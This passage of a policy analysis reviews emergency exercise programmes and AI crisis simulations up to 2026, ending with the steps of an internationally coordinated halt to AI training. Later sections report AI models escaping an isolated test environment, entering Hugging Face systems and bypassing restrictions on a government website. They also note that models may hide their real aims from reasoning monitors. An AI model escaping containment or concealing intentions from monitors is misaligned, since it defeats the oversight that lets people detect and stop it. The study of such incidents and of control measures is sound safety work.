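The department's 2014 test sale avoided many of these problems. It moved 5 million barrels, less than 3 per cent of the volume released in 2022, so it used little of the reserve. The oil passed through commercial pipelines and storage, where officials found constraints that a discussion would probably have missed. Unlike the 2022 release, the test sale led to a formal evaluation. The sale could not test whether 32 governments would agree to act, but other members could use similar small sales to check whether they can deliver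 the oil they promise.

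## Why exercise programmes decay and their findings repeat

Organisers of oil, nuclear and health exercises have often identified real weaknesses and then reported the same ones again years later. In 2013, for example, the IAEA found that neighbouring countries consulted each other on protective measures hardly more than in 2005. Sociologists and political scientists have tried to explain why organisations keep plans and exercises that do little to prepare them. They have mostly studied domestic disasters in the United States, so their explanations apply to international exercises only by analogy, though many of the incentives are the same.

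### Plans and reports that reassure

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke examines how governments and companies plan for nuclear meltdowns, giant oil spills and nuclear attacks. Clarke calls many of these plans "fantasy documents", which have no chance of working but persuade the public and the organisations themselves that someone is in control.

In March 1989 the oil tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 10 million gallons of oil off Alaska. According to GAO's *Coast Guard* (1989), the company operating the ship had designed its response plan for spills less than 1 per cent as large. Its staff could have rehearsed that plan perfectly and still have been unprepared. A realistic plan for a spill of that size would have been awkward to write, because no available technology could cope with one.

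Clarke and Perrow use the case of the Shoreham nuclear power station in New York State, which never entered commercial service, to argue that organisations justify increasingly complex systems with emergency plans. In their view, organisations have little or no experience of the emergencies concerned, so they rarely discover that the plans are unrealistic. A demanding exercise could supply some of that experience, but an easy one would add to the false reassurance. Japan's nuclear drills before 2011 were easy in this sense because they never combined an earthquake with a reactor accident.

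The theory is easy to apply too widely. Honest planners can also be wrong, so a plan's failure does not prove that it was written for show.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland extended the idea to the reports that follow disasters in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009). Officials often produce these reports to prove that someone in authority has "done something". Birkland's *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013) summarises five typical responses. Governments may change policy without investigating, investigate superficially, or make changes unrelated to what the investigators recommended. They may also investigate carefully and then do nothing, as Britain largely did after Exercise Alice. Only the fifth response is a careful investigation that leads to a suitable change. Birkland's example is the inquiry into the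 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, after which NASA inspected heat shields much more closely.

Donahue and Tuohy (2006), in *Lessons We Don't Learn*, reviewed reports on large emergencies from the previous two decades and spent a day with 11 experienced American incident managers to find out why lessons fail to last. The same problems with command, communications, planning, resources and public information kept returning. The managers said that writing a report makes an agency feel it has learned something. Staff then get too little practice in the new procedure to trust it, and under stress they go back to the old one. Nobody notices until the next disaster, because agencies wait to see an improvement instead of testing for it.

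This was a small, informal study that excluded reports on exercises, so its criticisms of exercises rest on the managers' own experience. But the managers also described a lesson that lasted. Within 18 months of the Columbine school shooting, police tactical teams across the United States had changed how they respond to a gunman. The managers credited public fear, the local police's admission that they had handled the attack badly, and the rapid circulation of the new method. Exercises seldom frighten the public, and they can't do so if their findings are kept secret.

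### Who benefits from a weak exercise

Announcing the date of an exercise suits nearly everyone, because agencies can arrange cover for their normal work and the right people are available. The managers told Donahue and Tuohy that exercises rarely come without warning and tend to build up gradually. Responders therefore get little practice with an emergency that overwhelms them from the start.

Organisers who depend on volunteers also have a reason to choose easy scenarios, since some responders stay away for fear of embarrassment. The managers complained that evaluators often have a correct answer in mind, do not reveal it, and then criticise people who miss it.

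Even an unannounced exercise can be easy. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ACN 101/17* (2017), an instruction to local units, limits unannounced oil spill exercises to the "average most probable discharge", a small and fairly routine spill. Units may not hold several exercises at once to strain a clean-up contractor, because the Coast Guard has no legal authority to do so. A company could therefore pass without showing that it could handle a spill as large as the Exxon Valdez's. The Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 019/26* (2026) still describes unannounced exercises as a "cornerstone" of its oil spill exercises.

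Sending junior stand-ins to exercises saves ministers' time and avoids a record of any bad decisions they might make. Managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study saw the same habit in real disasters, when agencies sent delegates who had no authority to make decisions to joint operations centres. Middle managers often wrote the plans, and senior officials received no formal training in them. A deputy is a reasonable substitute only if they would also have the power to act in a real emergency.

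Confidential reports protect agencies from blame and lawsuits. Holdeman, who formerly ran emergency management in King County, Washington, suspects in *Pandemic Exercises* that officials kept the results of Britain's Cygnus exercise quiet because they had no answer to the weaknesses it exposed. This is a guess about British motives, but the incentive is common. Hiding weaknesses can also backfire. Managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study said that officials announce successful exercises, the public concludes that all is well, and the agencies do not get the money to fix what went wrong. Publishing a report does not solve this by itself. POGO, an American watchdog group, criticised a public report on offshore oil spill exercises for saying that "over-coaching" sometimes occurred without explaining what that meant.

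If a recommendation has an owner and a deadline, someone can later be blamed for not carrying it out. The police in Manchester, England, left a known problem unfixed. In May 2016 they took part in Exercise Winchester Accord, a mock terrorist attack on a shopping centre. The force duty officer, who runs the first stage of the police response, could not keep up with the work. An inspector from the police watchdog warned an assistant chief constable about the same risk that year. On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and the duty officer again had too much to do. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response 'overburdened by number of tasks'* reports that the public inquiry called the 2016 exercise a "significant missed opportunity".

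A second exercise, in July 2016, had simulated an attack in the part of the arena where the bomb exploded, according to The Independent. Greater Manchester Police have acknowledged that they did not act on lessons from earlier exercises about the duty officer's workload. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its account of the inquiry that some of the emergency services had no system to ensure that their staff learned from exercises.

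Skipping an exercise saves money and staff time immediately, and the harm may never become visible. That makes long gaps between exercises, such as the IEA's gap of more than six years, easy to tolerate. But holding more exercises is not always the solution. The managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study said they were "already exercised to death" and wanted fewer exercises with narrower aims. They also pointed out that different people attend each time, so few get to correct their own mistakes.

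Attendance is easy to count and rarely embarrasses anyone. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), listed a "record number of veteran organizations" among the achievements of its Cyber Storm VIII exercise. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ACN 104/18* (2018) required most units to hold four unannounced exercises a year, and headquarters reported how many were held and how many were successfully completed as a measure of performance. This discourages units from skipping exercises but gives them little reason to test the company most likely to fail.

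### Whether exercises improve performance

The case for exercises is strongest for their immediate effects. Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues reviewed 86 studies, 65 of them American, in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). After an exercise, participants usually knew more about plans and procedures and felt more confident, and organisations found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies examined whether the effects carried over into daily work or a real emergency.

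Later reviews have not filled that gap. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 papers, many of which relied on questionnaires, debriefings or tests straight after the exercise. *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* (Waring, Moisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and found that participants knew their roles better, communicated better and felt less stress. They learned more when the exercise was realistic and long enough for them to review and correct their actions.

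*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 relevant studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the reviewers' quality checks. Chambers and colleagues also searched the 86 studies from 2017, so the reviews overlap and their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The reviews mainly summarise findings in words and give no reliable average for how much an exercise improves performance.

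The Manchester bombing allowed a rare comparison because, two months earlier, the city's health services had held two exercises to try out a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, 108 health staff discussed an emergency with about 400 casualties. Exercise Socrates simulated an attack on Manchester airport in real time, with 187 simulated casualties. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in 2017, 79 of them in Manchester. The table gives average ratings, where higher is better. The last column is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

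| Rating | Had exercised (36 people) | Had not (50 people) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own training for the incident | 3.61 | 3.06 | 0.001 |
| Own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 | 0.51 |
| Organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.86 |
| Organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 | 0.48 |

Training was the only one of 18 such measures on which the groups differed significantly. The gap was fairly large, about 0.7 of a standard deviation, but it measures how prepared people felt, not how well they treated patients. Skryabina and colleagues call their results "strong objective evidence", but that overstates what a voluntary survey can show when people rated themselves months later. On the other hand, the survey was small enough to miss a moderate effect on performance, and staff who had not taken part in an exercise worked beside colleagues who had, which may have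 narrowed the differences between the groups.

The interviews are more persuasive because they describe particular changes. Hospitals used the new plan on the night because the Socrates exercise had given them confidence in it. One responder kept operating space free for head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise. Of the 28 survey respondents who had attended Socrates, 24 said that an exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. This suggests that practice helps more than discussion, though the numbers are small.

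Police and hospitals got very different results from exercises held before the same attack. The hospitals had practised more recently and fixed several faults in the weeks before the attack, while the police had a year to fix a known fault and did not. Their tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the hospitals' faster repairs probably explain part of the difference.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

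There is good evidence that no-notice tests find faults. For *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases*, Foote, Styles and Quinn (2017) sent actors feigning symptoms of measles or MERS into 49 New York emergency departments. At most two employees per hospital knew about the test. Staff masked and isolated the actor in 74 of 95 visits, but 19 hospitals failed to do so at least once. Staff took both steps 88 per cent of the time when they asked about recent travel and 21 per cent when they did not. Asking about travel more consistently was therefore a specific, inexpensive improvement that hospitals could make.

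The evidence that such tests improve performance is weaker. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) describes 50 similar drills in New York clinics over three rounds. The share of actors who received a mask at the first point of contact rose from 47 to 75 per cent, but the 13 groups of clinics that took part more than once did not become significantly faster or better at screening or isolating patients. About 95 per cent of participants still said the drill had made them better prepared, which is a good reason to distrust satisfaction surveys as a measure of improvement.

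The study could have missed small gains because it was designed to detect changes of at least five minutes. The organisers also preferred to visit a different clinic in each group every time, so the drills mainly tested whether lessons had spread between clinics. They were a weaker test of whether staff who had failed once would do better on a second attempt.

The case for publishing findings rests on examples such as Columbine, and none of the four reviews compares programmes that publish with programmes that do not. To encourage honesty, Donahue and Tuohy recommend protecting reports from lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. A workable compromise would be to publish each organisation's times and failures but keep individuals' accounts confidential.

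The evidence for tracking corrective actions also consists mostly of examples. The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) tells British organisations to have a system for learning from exercises. GMFRS, the Greater Manchester fire service, has published a dated list of its changes since the bombing. One is a radio channel shared by the emergency services' control rooms, which test it three times a day. Without such communication on the night of the attack, some services did not receive vital information. The frequent tests make this entry more convincing than a revised manual would be, because staff will quickly notice if the channel stops working.

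Retesting failed items is the most direct remedy. FEMA's rules for American nuclear power stations provide for a "remedial exercise" when an earlier one reveals faults serious enough to endanger the public. Chambers and colleagues report that researchers at RAND, a policy institute, drew on 31 tabletop exercises with health departments when they advised organisers to build exercises around weaknesses found in earlier ones instead of starting from a scenario. The logic is sound, but the reviews do not measure how much retesting helps, and an organisation that passes a retest on an announced date may not stay prepared.

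### How an outsider can tell

People outside a programme usually see only announcements and an occasional report. Those can still reveal a good deal.

| Evidence | Working programme | Ritual programme |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Response times and failures, comparable with the last exercise | Attendance figures and praise |
| Difficulty | Some participants fail, and later scenarios are harder | Everyone succeeds every time |
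| Participants | People who could decide in a real emergency | Specialists who guess what a minister would do |
| Notice | Some tests come without warning | Everyone always knows the date |
| Recommendations | Each has an owner and a deadline | Officials "accept" them or "take them forward" |
| Next exercise | Tests the earlier failures again | Produces the same recommendations |
| Missed exercises | Organisers explain the delay and set a new date | The schedule lapses without comment |

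*From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, a 2026 study of health emergency planning in Europe, shows how to sort such evidence. It collected 21 pieces of evidence on exercises and learning from 15 public sources. Ten showed that a policy existed, 13 showed that an arrangement was in place, seven came from completed exercises, and only one came from a real event. Some pieces fell into more than one category. A country with many entries in the first two categories and none in the others may be well prepared, but outsiders have no evidence that it is.

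The most convincing sign that an exercise programme works is a published failure followed by a pass on the same test, preferably without notice and with different staff on duty. A run of good results does not prove that it works. A programme that keeps its findings secret is not necessarily a ritual, because some weaknesses are dangerous to publish.

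## AI crisis simulations up to late 2026

Researchers and officials have played through hundreds of simulated AI crises since 2018. Most of the exercises with published results were games that explored what people might choose. Few tested an agreed procedure, partly because governments have not yet agreed on a procedure for an AI halt.

### How a game differs from an exercise

An exploratory game starts with a problem that has no agreed response. The organisers describe an invented crisis and record what the players argue about, ask for and decide. There is no correct answer, so the players cannot fail. A procedural exercise tests a written plan. Evaluators check whether people follow the plan, how long each step takes and whether the plan works. The IAEA's communication tests are a simple example of such an exercise.

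The IEA's Paris session and most AI games are both tabletop exercises, but the IEA's delegates rehearse a system that their governments have already used in real emergencies. Players in an AI game usually have to invent the response as they go.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommends games for problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet. This is a good reason to use them for AI, but it limits what the results can show. If four groups of players all want a private channel to Beijing, real officials would probably want one too, but the result does not show that anyone in Beijing would answer. Games can help officials write a procedure, but an exercise is needed to test whether people can carry it out.

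### Simulated races to build advanced AI

The longest-running game with published findings is Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018 as unstructured role play and became a tabletop exercise with fixed rules in 2019. Players represent governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

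Players representing companies usually stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. Companies tended to side with their home governments, which produced an American and a Chinese bloc. The side losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Governments made policy slowly and mostly in reaction to events. Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events.

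Players sometimes agreed to slow development and concentrate on safety, but even then they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, for example by nationalising companies or forming a partnership with them. Disruptions to the computer chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and they made the situation less stable.

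These findings come from the game's three lead facilitators, who answered an independent specialist's structured questions about what they had seen. Their impressions are weaker evidence than a record of each decision would be. The rules also put players in a race from the start, so the fact that they raced is less informative than the fragility of their agreements. The game may exaggerate deception, though, because a player who cheats faces no real consequences. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and players probably portrayed foreign leaders no better.

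### RAND's simulated American committee

RAND runs a series of simulations called "Day After" AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of these simulations, and the players have included policymakers, business leaders, academics and international partners. Girven, a RAND researcher, says their aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

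In the sessions Smith and colleagues describe, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

Four groups played the same scenario, with small changes between sessions, over two months starting in spring 2025. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that can act on their own. Nobody controls these agents, and they are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

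| Players | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience, and the third had just one such player. RAND wanted a wide range of backgrounds, which helps reveal problems that officials might overlook but makes the sessions a poorer guide to what a real committee would decide.

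All four groups tried to work out who had launched the attack, because their response depended on the answer. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and tried to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If AI agents had acted alone, the groups wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both. An AI halt could raise the same difficulty, since the country whose cooperation matters most might also be the main suspect. The groups identified some steps worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

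Every group also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Players did not know which systems were most vulnerable or what they could safely switch off. The government would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. One group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the communications networks that officials would use to organise the shutdown. Players concluded that the United States had neither a plan for this nor the means to carry one out.

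The players discussed shutting down robots, vehicles and infrastructure, so their discussion provides little evidence about how hard it would be to stop AI training. A result more relevant to a halt is that some players in every session argued that the country would need better AI to defend itself against such attacks, and wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the crisis. A real committee might therefore disagree about whether to stop training at all, even if it had a well-rehearsed way of doing so.

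All four groups thought it would help to set up a private channel with China in advance, for use if AI agents escaped control. RAND's sessions had no Chinese delegation, so participants could not explore whether the Chinese government would want such a channel or what it would ask for in return.

RAND has also published reports on other scenarios. The first, from October 2025, covers one called Two Moonshots (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The largest published set of sessions concerns a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Its ten sessions had 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*).

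Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a ready-made response plan to criticise, or a reliable way to identify the attacker. Providing a plan would make the sessions more like a procedural exercise, although players would still discuss the plan rather than carry it out.

### Three European cabinets and a state-backed developer

RAND's European branch used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

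In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that developed it. In the second half, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. This model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The government loses most of its leverage because pressure on a single company can no longer contain the problem.

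Officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a more routine problem, when they could have been responding. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on what counts as a crisis. The oil treaty defines a crisis by fixed percentages of lost supply, but lost oil is much easier to measure than the danger from an AI model. The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves and depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

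Acting against the developer was also politically awkward, because the cabinet would have had to admit that its oversight had failed and accept the consequences of turning against a company it had promoted as a national asset. This is probably the most useful finding for an AI halt, since a government might have to stop a company that it has funded or that its economy depends on. The IAEA's worldwide exercises don't test this kind of reluctance because their hosts are cooperative.

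The officials wanted international arrangements that could take effect quickly, because negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks with only a few trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Each session simulated a single country's cabinet, so it was a weak test of how long real negotiations would take, and the slow talks probably reflected the script or the officials' own experience. But because senior officials in three countries faced the same scenario, the sessions are better evidence about European governments than a single workshop would be.

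### A possible loss of control at an AI laboratory

The scenario closest to one that might lead to a halt comes from *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute held a single session in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Its account does not give the number of players.

Players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They then saw signs of foreign interference, followed by a report that China might have developed AGI. Some players represented American bodies such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and others represented foreign governments, including China's. They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, coordinate between organisations with different priorities and choose a proportionate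 response.

One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. This was one person's impression and doesn't establish what governments have prepared. His doubt is reasonable for a plan that covers every AI emergency, but less so for a narrower one, such as a procedure for stopping training. That procedure would not need to anticipate every reason for using it, just as the IEA can release oil after either a hurricane or a war.

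In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise on AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, but describes its findings as preliminary.

### Chatham House on preparing in advance

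Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has studied how governments could prepare for an AI crisis, using interviews and the history of earlier emergencies. It argues that governments in a crisis seldom create new arrangements and more often speed up the use of existing ones. It therefore recommends drafting agreements that can lie "dormant" until governments need them. It cites an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, for which a full American-led draft was ready years before countries were willing to adopt it in 2016.

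Chatham House also wants national emergency powers that take effect automatically when certain conditions are met. These would let a government demand data quickly and temporarily restrict operations, subject to court review. The oil-sharing treaty's measures also take effect by default.

One of its historical cases shows what can happen without such arrangements. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House notes that some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Local managers could act faster than the central authorities, but they had to guess whether a shutdown was necessary. Operators of computing centres might also have to decide whether to shut down on their own if they heard of an AI emergency before receiving any official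 order.

The institute recommends scenario exercises to build "muscle memory" among decision-makers, citing interviewees and earlier studies. It also mentions its own exercises but does not give the number of sessions or players, and reports only that they made participants consider the wider effects of their choices on governance. It is also doubtful that a game builds muscle memory, which people develop by repeating the same actions. An official who attends one discussion of an AI crisis may understand the problem better without having practised any part of the response.

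### Which countries have held AI exercises

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), whose writing group is based mainly in Beijing, uses public information to grade 24 countries on 22 measures of how ready they are to govern advanced AI. Two of the measures take AI exercises into account.

| Measure | Share with "relatively stable arrangements" | How exercises count |
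|---|---|---|
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Under 30 per cent, or at most seven countries | A country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024 |
| Responding to AI incidents at home | Around 40 per cent, or about ten countries | An exercise since 2024 counts, but so does handling a real incident |

Neither figure shows how many countries have held exercises. The cross-border measure also requires a country to have signed an agreement to share information about AI risks or issued joint safety guidance with foreign institutions, so a country that joined an exercise but did neither would receive a lower grade. A country could qualify under the domestic measure without having held an exercise.

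The comparison also does not measure how well participants performed. It counts a routine cybersecurity drill with an AI scenario the same as a rehearsal by a national cabinet, and it could not include exercises that governments kept secret. Still, the low cross-border figure probably means that international exercises are uncommon, since joint exercises are harder to keep secret than national ones.

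The World Internet Conference recommends cross-border contact points, response deadlines and joint exercises. It cites WHO's April 2026 exercise, Polaris II, the second in its series, as a possible model. These are sensible choices because they would give organisers something to time and score.

### Finance ministries plan their own exercises

On 16 October 2026, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on the risks AI poses to finance. Their finance ministers and central bank governors had met in Bangkok the day before. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the ministers had approved the plan. *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that officials had not yet announced a date for the exercises.

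In May, the G7's Cyber Expert Group completed a simulation of a large cyberattack affecting several members, EconoTimes reports. Chatham House points out that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, has crisis arrangements that it could extend to shocks caused by AI. Finance officials may therefore test real procedures sooner than other parts of government. But their exercises will probably concern keeping banks running after an attack, not ordering an AI company to stop training.

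### Companies rehearse the political aftermath

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have privately worked through scenarios in which the public and politicians turn against them after an AI disaster, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

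OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. No one has published the number of sessions or participants, or any results.

The companies' planners assume that Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut down AI. They expect the attempt to run into trouble because many members of Congress know little about AI, the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure, and people have already downloaded many open-weight models. Curi reports that the planning focuses mainly on educating Congress, and nothing in that account suggests that the sessions include practice in carrying out a shutdown.

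In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) criticises these rehearsals as the latest version of a story that has shaped American cybersecurity policy for thirty years. In that story, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the catastrophe, or fear of it, will make Washington act. Journalists then treat important people's worry as evidence of the danger. Lawson compares the exercises to marketing aimed at Congress.

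The phrase "day after" was the title of a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and RAND adopted it for its planning method in the early 1990s. Lawson recalls a 1996 RAND study with a scenario of devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson argues that in the real war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks were the least effective of Iran's responses up to October.

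The criticism is strongest against the companies' private sessions, because a company that chooses the scenario, keeps the discussion secret and then advises Congress has an obvious interest in the conclusion. It is weaker against RAND, which has published the design of its sessions, its players' backgrounds and some of their disagreements. Lawson also accepts that contingency planning is valuable and that some researchers use wargames systematically.

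Current warnings about AI may be right even though people exaggerated the threat of cyberattacks in the past. Curi cites a hacker who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers in South Korea. The theft was serious, but far less harmful than the loss of power and water that the executives imagine. A procedural exercise would depend less on such predictions, because a company can measure how quickly it stops a computing job without persuading anyone that a disaster is near.

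### Whether anyone has rehearsed a halt to training

None of these published accounts describes a test of an international halt to AI training. Such a test may still have taken place, since RAND has run far more sessions than these reports cover, and governments and companies may rehearse in private.

Intelligence Rising came closest to the diplomacy of a halt, because its players negotiated agreements to slow development and then decided whether to keep them. RAND's American sessions covered shutdown orders, but only from one government and for other kinds of machines. The Institute for Security and Technology's session dealt with the uncertain early reports that might lead a government to consider a halt. Players in these tabletop games did not have to reach a duty officer in a foreign capital at night, get a minister to sign an order or confirm that a distant data centre had complied.

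## The steps of an AI halt and how fast each must be

None of the published AI simulations timed a halt, and organisers cannot time a procedure until someone divides it into steps. The IAEA's report on its 2013 exercise was useful because it separated Morocco's delays from the agency's own. A coordinated AI halt would need at least eight steps.

| Step | Who would probably act | What governments must settle beforehand |
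|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer's monitoring staff, or outside testers | Which events count |
| Notify | The developer tells its government, which tells the others | Contact points and a deadline |
| Verify | Technical experts from several countries | What evidence the developer must share |
| Decide | Ministers, or a council of the parties | Who can call a halt, and who can block one |
| Order | Each government, under its own law | The legal power and a draft order |
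| Stop | Developers and computing centres | Which computing jobs must end |
| Confirm | Inspectors, or monitoring equipment | What counts as proof |
| Resume | The body that called the halt | The conditions for restarting |

Published proposals deal mostly with the later, technical steps. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett et al., 2025) outlines measures that governments could prepare so that they can jointly stop dangerous AI development and use. The paper describes its ideas as "relatively nascent".

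*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into AI chips, a register of where the chips are, and laws such as export controls. One mechanism is offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless its owner obtains a new licence. This could end a training run even if the operator refused to cooperate, but it might be slow. If licences lasted 30 days and expired on different dates, a chip would keep running for 15 days on average after the authorities stopped renewing them. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to use.

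The most complete plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to prevent the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

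The treaty would be a standing ban, possibly lasting decades, so officials would only have to establish that a run was too large. In an emergency halt, governments would decide after signs of danger appeared, and the first four steps would happen under pressure. The treaty's system for tracking chips would help with the last three steps in either case.

### Detecting an event and telling others

Governments need a definition of the events that could lead to a halt. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents needed international coordination, two needed a lower-level alert, and three needed neither.

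Of the ten incidents, the closest to a reason for a halt involved an autonomous agent that had pursued its own strategy, and it produced only an alert. The criteria require immediate escalation when a developer loses control, even if nobody has been harmed, so the result presumably depended on whether this case counted as a loss of control. Ten incidents are too few to show how often such criteria would fail, but governments would argue about borderline cases like this one.

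Existing laws mostly require an incident to be reported only after it has caused harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's law on frontier models, developers must report the escape or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if it causes death, injury or property damage. The EU's AI Act also makes harm a condition for reporting in most cases. But a developer may know that its model has escaped without ever learning what the model did afterwards. A halt would come too late if it depended on the same conditions.

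OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that automatic detection can be fast. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models broke out of their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 4 July an internal software service that the models had misused failed, and OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. On 20 September a research model sent a question to an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions. OpenAI had expanded its monitoring by then, and the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.

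These monitoring systems examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims. A model that hid its intentions might therefore take much longer to detect.

Telling others took much longer than detection. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. The delay was at least two months, most of a 90-day training run, though some of that time may have passed before OpenAI itself noticed. A contact point that answers within minutes does not help if the developer has not yet contacted its own government.

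### Verifying the danger and deciding

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different responses to two kinds of emergency. In an accidental loss of control, for example when many AI agents interact too quickly for people to supervise them, automatic circuit-breakers should cut in, like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange. If an AI system is deliberately resisting human control, officials should escalate in authorised stages and keep checking what is happening. The measures range from isolating one system, through cutting off computing, to shutting down power grids.

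Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and expects the response to work even if detection and verification work poorly. That is plausible for a circuit-breaker, which needs only a measurement and a limit, but much less plausible for a halt that several governments must agree to. In RAND's simulations, the groups could not settle on a response until they knew who was behind the attack.

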